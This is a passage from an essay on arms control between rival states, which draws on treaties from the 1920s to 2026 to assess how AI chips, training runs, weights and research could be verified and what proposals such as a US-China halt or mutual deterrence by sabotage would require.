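Hostility therefore matters mainly because of what a rival would do with the information. Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam. The United States was covertly trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted inspections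 and there would have been no war in 2003. This counterfactual is bold because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent.

Inspection can reveal too much even to a friend. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. It had let its stocks of war material run dangerously low. Good relations would not have removed its objection, because it feared that inspections would show France, which it had promised to defend, how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise.

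Hostile states can sometimes design monitoring that avoids the problem. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators replaced "anytime anywhere" inspections with access to one missile factory and a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Relations were also improving by then, so the sensor doesn't fully explain the agreement. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral monitor, but each side would have to believe that the other hadn't infiltrated it. Their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, although they chose the cases for variety rather than at random.

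### Doubt can help

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that agreements become more likely when a state grows less sure what its rival wants, typically after a change of leader or domestic unrest. For example, a government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't sign an agreement. If a new leader lowers that to, say, 60%, a deal with strict inspections may be worth the risk. Similar doubt leads friendly states to put informal arrangements in writing, usually with little monitoring beyond self-reporting.

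If Vaynman is right, a state doesn't have to trust its rival before it negotiates, and a new leader can make an agreement possible before anyone knows whether relations will improve.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before verification matters, and it finds little sign of that openness today. But states can be open to a deal without being on good terms. According to War on the Rocks, experience beyond the American-Russian relationship shows that states can reach arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

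### Which technologies states can inspect

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. Political scientists have compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, looking at two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but many military drones look like civilian ones. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more inspection a treaty needs.

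Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It affects what inspection gives away, because someone inspecting a technology with many uses gets to see much else besides. Several technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases: long-range missiles since 1970 and early spacecraft. States reached agreements on both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. States often reached limited agreements, which they checked with their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
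| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases. States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear material, but reached no agreement on early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. |

Space technology is the most useful comparison because its military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart while the main rivals remained the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had military and commercial uses that neither side wanted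 inspectors to see. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The same two governments signed agreements limiting missiles during those years, so the state of their relations can't explain why one set of talks succeeded and the other failed.

The comparison is limited because the scholars who proposed the two properties also classified the cases, and two of the four groups are small. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so no case closely resembles an AI chip. They still predict that AI will join the worst group and that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states agree on behaviour instead of capabilities. For AI, this could mean promising not to use it to attack power grids. But states could respond only after the damage, which is little use against a system that might permanently escape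 human control.

### Chips, training runs, weights and research

The pessimistic prediction treats AI as one technology, but its parts differ a great deal.

Large clusters of AI chips are easy to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could locate them. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. One H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Chip makers also keep sales records, although Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

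Small clusters are easier to hide but slower. By one estimate, 100,000 H100s could carry out a training run of $10^{24}$ operations in about three hours, 1,000 would take 12 days, and 16 would take two years. Rivals could therefore begin by counting chips at the largest sites, which, like battleships, they can watch without much help from each other.

Seeing what the chips are doing is much harder. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so checking limits on training requires inspectors in the building or chips that can report their own use. The same building may also serve banks and armed forces, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that inspectors could learn about the hardware's vulnerabilities and the site's security systems.

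A tamper-proof device that revealed only whether chips were training a model could do for data centres what the missile sensor did for the Soviet factory. The methods for this were still at an early stage in 2025. Scher and colleagues doubt that the security features on existing chips would withstand a determined state, and owners could decline to install tracking software. Scher and colleagues therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access, the option that reveals most to a rival. Mathematical proofs that a system meets a specification might avoid some of this exposure, but Bucknall and colleagues consider these methods badly underdeveloped for large language models.

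Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, have both of the properties that make inspection difficult. Anyone with access can copy them without leaving anything for a satellite to see, and an inspector who could examine them freely might also be able to steal them. In this they resemble cyber weapons, on which states have reached no arms control agreement. Rivals share an interest in keeping weights away from terrorists, though, and Bucknall and colleagues think rival states could develop common security standards without revealing the weights. An agreement on weights would also be hard to add later. As Scher and colleagues point out, once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would have to monitor everyday use as well.

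Research on algorithms is probably the hardest to verify, because it consists largely of ideas. Scher and colleagues would ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research. But a state could also use interviews with a rival's best scientists to recruit spies. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign and dangerous AI are hard to tell apart.

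Limits on chips and training runs will weaken unless states also limit research into better algorithms. Such algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require no approval below $10^{22}$. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, a capability that now takes $10^{24}$ operations would take only $10^{22}$ after a little over four years, since $3^{4.2}$ is about 100. Hostile states might well manage to count each other's chips, but unless they could also restrain research, the count would be a poorer guide each year to what those chips could produce.

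### Safety research with a rival

Joint safety research doesn't require states to accept any limits, but it can still help an enemy. Bucknall and colleagues look for research that two rivals could share at little risk. They ask whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification methods to be one of the safest areas for rivals to cooperate on. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used reveals nothing about how to train a better model, and it can deal with facts that both sides already know. But designing a device for a particular chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and a rival could hide a flaw in the shared method to cheat later. The researchers propose developing the methods openly and paying outsiders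 to find flaws.

Shared protocols are also well suited to cooperation between hostile states. These are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company should check before release. They mostly record what everybody already knows, and nobody needs access to anybody else's systems. The danger is political, because states and companies have often used standards bodies to favour their own products.

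Testing models together is riskier. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve a model. Telling models to "think step by step" began as one such technique. Tests of hacking ability may also expose secrets about cyber defence. Sharing computing equipment is in some respects riskier still, because a partner can use it for other purposes or tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out joint testing or shared equipment, and they think partners could safely share some testing software.

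The ranking covers only the risks of each kind of research and leaves the benefits for later work, so a low-risk area isn't necessarily a valuable one. A protocol that records what is already widely known may be safe largely because it changes little. Verification research has a stronger case because it could make inspections less revealing, which hostile states most need in order to agree on anything larger. One state can do this research alone, but a rival is more likely to trust a method it helped design.

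### A staged agreement between the United States and China

Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the text as one example of such an agreement.

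They also sketch a path to it, which they call hypothetical. They don't specify how good relations would have to be at each stage, but the contents suggest an answer:

| Stage | What the states do | What it needs from their relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their leaders promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Each state tracks chips and studies verification. | Leaders willing to issue a joint statement. The tracking and research need no consent. |
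| 2 | Officials set up secure lines, exchange yearly confidential reports on major AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. | Some goodwill, because neither side can fully check the reports. |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways of checking chip use. | Willingness to let a rival see some facilities. |
| 4 | The limits take effect. | Little goodwill if verification works, but a low enough risk of attack to make inspections tolerable. |
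| 5 | They work on making superintelligence safe. | A pact that outlasts changes of government. |
| 6 | They build it. | Agreement on who will control it. |

Later stages don't always require better relations than earlier ones. The second stage may require more goodwill than the fourth, because states would exchange sensitive facts before they had reliable ways of checking them. A rival could use a list of data centres' locations and capacities to choose targets, although satellites already reveal the largest sites, so the risk is mainly to the others. The last stage would bring back the original reason for the race, since each side would again have to consider how bad it would be if the other controlled the result.

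Scher and colleagues expect very little trust between the United States and China, so their agreement lets each country use its own intelligence services to verify compliance. They admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the coalition to alliances that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The plan therefore relies more on shared fear than on friendship. Shared fear can lead rivals to negotiate, but inspections would still reveal just as much about each side.

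Critics who would rather slow AI down under supervision than halt it doubt that the pact would last, because any major government might change its mind over 30 years. Some of them report that similar arrangements often broke down in their war games. The critics also object that a ban on AI research would slow the safety work that the halt is meant to make time for.

The draft is meant to discourage withdrawal. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could use force against a new project as a last resort. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each power could permanently shut down the other's data centres with a kill switch. This might remove the need for trust in peacetime. But a state that expected a war would be giving its enemy a way to disable its AI on the first day, so the states that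 trusted each other least would be the least willing to accept the switch.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal relies on the threat of force. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. The paper assumes that the great powers will remain hostile, and argues that any of them would sabotage a rival's AI project before it could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the means, from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on chips and power supplies. If every power expects sabotage, none has much reason to seek that dominance.

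Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing incentives that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. Their strategy, outlined in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, combines this deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness.

The payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma show why this could work without any improvement in relations. Mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state and racing alone was worth 5. If sabotage ruins a lone racer's project with probability $q$ and leaves it with nothing, racing alone is worth $5(1-q)$, which is less than 4 once $q$ is above 20%. A fairly weak threat therefore turns the game into a trust dilemma. But the more a state expects to gain from racing alone, the harder it is to deter. If racing alone were worth 40, because the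 prize was permanent dominance, $q$ would have to exceed 90%.

For $q$ to be high, a rival must be likely both to notice the project in time and to stop it. If it has a 70% chance of doing each, $q$ is 49%. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the underlying assumption that there is some level of progress rivals can watch for and interrupt before anyone reaches superintelligence. Rivals would need to see inside data centres and laboratories, as they would under a treaty, but they would have to rely entirely on spies.

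The main objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. A training run may look alarming to one government and ordinary to another, so a state might strike too early or wait too long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms would make any such balance temporary. They also worry that, in the meantime, each state would want to build AI that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals. They concede that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

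Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states are likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right stabilizing measures can turn this impulse into deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise says that MAIM can prevent escalation "if carefully maintained". This is a reasonable answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peace that isn't available. It is less convincing about red lines. Deterrence doesn't require friendship or voluntary inspections, but rivals would still need working channels to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and they would have to be believed.

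Deterrence also requires each side to remain vulnerable. A state might move its data centres underground only to protect them, but its rival would expect to lose the ability to deter it and would have a reason to strike before the work was finished.

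## What happened to cooperation between rivals in the past

States have tried to limit dangerous technologies by agreement for more than a century, often while preparing to fight each other. The easiest way to compare these attempts is to ask how good relations were beforehand, what triggered the effort, how the parties checked compliance, and what happened when relations worsened. The last question matters a great deal for AI, because an agreement that enemies can't keep through a crisis would fail when people most needed it.

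### Agreements made in hostile years

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Assembly to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later gave away more than a billion doses of vaccine, and from 1967 an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's campaign. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Cooperation continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, probably because neither superpower had to give up anything it valued. Compliance also needed little checking, since a country that hid an outbreak mostly harmed itself. But the two countries learned nothing about each other's military intentions from the campaign. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said the programme had been producing smallpox as a weapon.

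Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, while Moscow and the West were in a standoff over Berlin. Their scientists had just spent 18 months working on the continent as part of an international research programme, and several governments had overlapping territorial claims that they did not want to fight over. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and lets the main parties inspect any station at any time. Rivals usually refuse such inspections because of what the inspectors would learn, but Antarctica had almost nothing worth attacking. Argentina and Britain, which claim some of the same Antarctic territory, both stayed in the treaty even though they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

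The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to two agreements within a year. During the crisis, American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the hotline, which they used during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In August 1963 they joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

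The test ban left out underground tests. The parties could detect the other kinds from a distance, but they thought they might have to visit the site to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. Despite their hostility, the governments therefore agreed to ban the tests they could monitor from home, but not underground ones. However, both militaries also wanted to keep testing, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing.

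The crisis also made both leaders generally more conciliatory, so it probably both improved relations and produced the agreements, as the common-cause explanation predicts. This doesn't mean that the two sides had become friendly, and both agreements outlasted the later low points of the Cold War.

In May 1972 President Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, through which the Soviet Union supplied its ally. Less than three weeks later he signed two agreements in Moscow. SALT I, the result of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each side to two missile-defence sites, so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles. Each side already had enough missiles to destroy the other, and an unlimited contest in missiles and defences would have been ruinously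 expensive. They used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

SALT I was a modest achievement, because it limited launchers and both sides responded by putting more warheads on each missile. Its successor, SALT II, never took effect because relations worsened. The US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Even so, both governments mostly kept to its limits until 1986. The ABM Treaty survived the Cold War but ended in 2002, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good, because the United States wanted missile defences against other countries. Evidently, an agreement that has survived years of hostility can still end when one party's goals change.

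The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) after relations between them had improved considerably, so it doesn't show that bitter enemies can disarm, although people often cite it as proof. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, some Soviet officials apparently feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, relations improved, and in 1987 the two sides agreed to destroy almost 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. The 1983 scare may have helped too, since President Ronald Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn that Soviet leaders really feared an American attack, but if so, it took four years and a new Soviet leader to have its effect. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused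 Russia of deploying a missile that it banned.

### Offers and treaties that failed

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed even though the danger was plain and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international agency control the raw materials and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries had been allies a year earlier, but their relations were quickly getting worse.

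*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously discussed ideas that would normally have seemed naive. One was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Of the researchers reviewed, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute its failure to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, and Boudreaux and colleagues add that Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviets would have had to stop before learning how to build a bomb, while the Americans would have kept that knowledge. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and he might have rejected fairer terms as well.

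This is evidence against the idea that a lead in strength produces cooperation, because the American lead was about as large as it could be and made the offer less acceptable to the Soviet Union. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers supported once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The 1972 limits also came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

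The naval treaties between the world wars lasted longer, but they did not survive a serious change in relations. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, mainly because they could not afford to keep building them so soon after the First World War. Japan accepted a limit of three tons for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese naval officers considered the ratio humiliating, and they gained influence after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits on its navy lapsed two years later. The main problem was that Japan no longer wanted what the treaties protected, rather than poor verification, since each country could see roughly what the others were building.

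The Biological Weapons Convention failed despite a thaw between the superpowers. States signed it in April 1972, six weeks before the missile agreements. The United States had unilaterally given up its own biological weapons in 1969. The convention bans developing and possessing such weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

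Washington and Moscow signed the missile agreements and the convention in the same spring. Both sides mostly kept to the missile limits, which satellites could check, but Moscow massively violated the biological weapons ban, which nobody could check. The violations began when relations were better than they had been for years, so a warm climate didn't prevent cheating. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections they couldn't find out otherwise. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has nonetheless helped to limit their spread, which may well be true for smaller states, though the taboo didn't stop the Soviet Union.

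### How New START ended

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Relations were fairly good at the time, and the two countries agreed to exchange data regularly and allow on-site inspections. The treaty also set up a standing commission where they could discuss problems, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit.

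Cooperation under New START broke down in stages, not all of them caused by hostility. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, both sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended data exchanges and inspections, saying it would resume them only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms talks. It promised to keep to the treaty's weapons limits. As far as American intelligence could tell, it mostly did, although the Federation of American Scientists quotes an official finding that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

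Hostility ended inspections, data exchanges and serious negotiations, but the limits largely held for another three years. Each side could still monitor the other by satellite, and both had planned their forces on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, which made restraint easier. This is encouraging for anyone who wants agreements to outlast a crisis, but these limits were already in place and did not have to be negotiated in 2023.

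In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reports that American officials wanted a new agreement that would cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and deal with China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying that the two countries were not discussing the matter and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

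In November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the declaration, first made by Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985, that nobody can win a nuclear war. They set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable. Trump called Putin "my friend", and the mood between the leaders was obviously better than in 2023, but this hasn't yet restored any limits or inspections.

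One obstacle is that China has a much smaller arsenal, with more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that this gives China less reason to accept limits. Beijing has traditionally insisted that the other two make deep cuts first. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether the omission is significant.

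More generally, governments have become less willing to keep arms control separate from their other disputes. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow often considered nuclear weapons too dangerous to let other disputes block talks about them, so Nixon could mine a Soviet ally's harbours and sign a treaty in Moscow in the same month. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this separation is probably no longer possible. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in 2023 that Moscow would not let Washington address only the issues that interested it, and in February 2026 he asked for far-reaching changes in American policy before any dialogue. China broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

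Cooperation may therefore require good relations because a government chooses to make them a condition. A state that cares less about an agreement than its rival can withhold cooperation to extract concessions elsewhere. If that is what Russia and China are doing, better verification won't help much. Either they would have to want the agreement enough to stop using it as leverage, or the other side would have to offer something in return.

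### Weapons that states tried to stop in advance

Most of these agreements dealt with weapons that already existed, but the ban on blinding lasers shows that states can sometimes act earlier. By 1995 several countries had worked on lasers that could destroy eyesight, a Chinese company was marketing one, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against them for years. That October, governments adopted a protocol that prohibits using laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. It took effect in 1998. Sandberg quotes the Red Cross as saying that no weapon of military interest had been banned before reaching the battlefield since 1868, when states banned exploding bullets.

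The great powers were on good terms when they agreed to the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and they have quarrelled a great deal since without bringing the weapons back. The protocol has no inspections. It probably held because armies didn't much want blinding lasers, which are of limited use against soldiers and look terrible to the public. Armies have also developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors, which may let them partly get around the ban. A 1977 convention against hostile uses of weather modification has been even easier to keep, since nobody has yet made such a weapon that works well.

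Atomic weapons are the opposite case, because governments wanted them badly and war was approaching. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade other scientists to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, so Germany could not learn from it. A French team published anyway. In 1940 Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement of graphite, which turned out to work well in reactors. German scientists chose scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much the unpublished measurement mattered. Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

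Hostility was the reason for secrecy, and couldn't prevent it, because secrecy didn't need an enemy's consent. But it did need the cooperation of scientists in friendly countries, and one refusal was enough to spoil much of the effect. It also didn't last long once the project was under way. Ord, another author in the same review, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He therefore advises against relying on secrecy to keep rivals so far behind that AI safety work can wait until a leading project is almost finished.

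### Sharing safety technology with a rival

In 2024 the political scientist Jeffrey Ding published a study of American attempts to help rivals make their nuclear weapons and materials safer. Such help is close to what advocates of differential technological development want states to do with AI. The United States had a reason to help even a hostile rival, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, but only some of the transfers worked.

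In the early 1960s, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons. The first locks were so simple that American officials could explain roughly how they worked without revealing how to build a better bomb. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described them in a public speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviets could then design their own version without trusting American equipment or letting the Americans see a Soviet warhead. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to illustrate that a leading state may share technology for its own benefit.

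Later locks were far more complicated, and engineers built them deep into the weapon, so a useful explanation might reveal how the weapon worked or how to defeat the lock. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists were interested in American help with such technology, but the United States did not provide it. American and Chinese laboratories did begin exchanges on less sensitive matters, but these stopped after a congressional committee accused China in a 1999 report of stealing American warhead designs.

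In Russia, by contrast, complex assistance worked during the same decade. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories installed systems for guarding and counting nuclear material at many sites. Blueprints would not have been enough, because the Americans had to learn how each site operated and the Russians had to learn to run and repair equipment they hadn't designed. This took repeated visits by people who came to know each other. The two governments also agreed to exchange some information on the safety of warheads.

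According to Hatz's summary, Ding argues that rivals need more trust to share more complex technologies. They can share a simple technology by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires close technical cooperation, in which each side risks exposing sensitive information. The recipient also needs trust, since a country that accepts an electronic lock from a rival may reasonably wonder whether the rival has kept a way to disable the weapon. Pakistan had similar worries after 2001, when the United States paid for training and equipment to protect Pakistani nuclear sites but did not share its own warhead locks.

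The explanation is persuasive, but the cases can't establish it firmly. Relations with Russia in the 1990s were more trusting than relations with China, but Russia was also short of money, its nuclear sites were in obvious danger, and its laboratories wanted the work. Domestic politics also contributed to the Chinese failure. A better test would be a complex transfer between hostile states without such pressures, and none of these cases is a clear success of that kind. Ding's theory predicts this absence, but we would also see it if hostile states rarely attempted such transfers.

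*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how trust between scientists begins. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, took part in much of this cooperation. American scientists tried to resume contact with China in 1963 but made almost no progress until Nixon's visit in 1972. After that, about five scientific delegations a year went in each direction. The two governments established full diplomatic relations in January 1979, and the number of exchanges tripled that year.

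The order of events can be read in more than one way. Scientists could do little before a political opening, but their exchanges then helped bring about full relations. Both governments also wanted a partner against the Soviet Union, which gave them a reason both to improve relations and to cooperate on science. Looking only at the years after 1979 might suggest that friendship had produced the cooperation.

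In early 1979 Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, had dinner with a Chinese physicist at a reception in Washington and said that he was interested in defence science. Agnew did not know that the physicist, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. The conversation led to an invitation, and Agnew eventually became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site, where his hosts let him take rock samples. He gave them to American scientists who wanted to know how the ground there would carry the shock of an explosion, which helps in estimating the size of a test from far away. The friendly visit therefore also improved American monitoring, though a suspicious government would have had an obvious reason to refuse it.

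Hecker argues that cooperation helped China build a modern system of nuclear regulation and protect its nuclear materials better. He also argues that Americans who attribute China's nuclear success mainly to theft underestimate its scientists. He has an obvious stake in the question. Still, other countries also benefit when China protects its nuclear material, so even stolen knowledge of how to do so would not have put them at a disadvantage.

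The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on the subject, according to NTI (2026). Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Informal contacts can apparently survive hostility that ends government programmes, although experts can't commit their governments to anything.

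### The pattern across the cases

| Case | Relations beforehand | Trigger | How the parties checked | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922 | Mixed, with suspicion between Japan and the United States | Cost of building battleships | Counting ships | Japan left |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Deteriorating | The atomic bomb | An international agency would have run the facilities | States never adopted it |
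| Smallpox eradication, from 1958 | Hostile | A deadly disease and a good vaccine | Counting cases | Continued |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Hostile | Joint science and competing claims | Inspectors anywhere | Survived |
| Hotline, 1963 | Hostile but easing | Cuban missile crisis | Little to check | Survived |
| Test ban, 1963 | Hostile but easing | Cuban missile crisis and fear of fallout | Detection from a distance | Survived |
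| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Easing | American renunciation and a UN campaign | No inspections | Soviet cheating had begun while relations were good |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Easing, despite the Vietnam War | Cost and rough equality | Satellites | Mostly held |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Improving | A new Soviet leader | Inspectors and satellites | Collapsed |
| Blinding-laser ban, 1995 | Good | Red Cross campaign | No inspections | Survived |
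| New START, 2010 | Fairly good | Expiry of an earlier treaty | Inspectors, data and satellites | Inspections stopped, then the limits expired |

Some forms of cooperation do not require peace. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and kept both arrangements for decades. They also agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

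Hostility seems to matter much more when an agreement requires inspectors at sensitive military sites. In the hostile years, the parties checked compliance from a distance or had little to hide in the places they opened. The two treaties in the table that put inspectors at the superpowers' missile bases, the INF Treaty and New START, came when relations were improving or fairly good. Ding's findings fit this too, since states shared the idea of a simple lock across a bitter divide but needed trust to install complicated systems at each other's sites. (Iraq accepted weapons inspectors when relations with the United States were terrible, but only after losing a war.)

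A clear danger often got negotiations started but did not guarantee a result, as the failure of the Baruch Plan shows. It worked best in 1963, when the parties could settle for measures that demanded little of them and were easy to check. Verification was not enough to save an agreement that a party no longer wanted. The agreements that survived bad relations tended to be those that required little of the parties, and that may explain their survival more than any skill in their design.

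Joint work on verification can make later cooperation possible. In 1974 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test on its own territory. Bucknall and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping to advance arms control, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The experiment was partly a result of quickly improving relations, but better relations alone had not solved the measurement problem.

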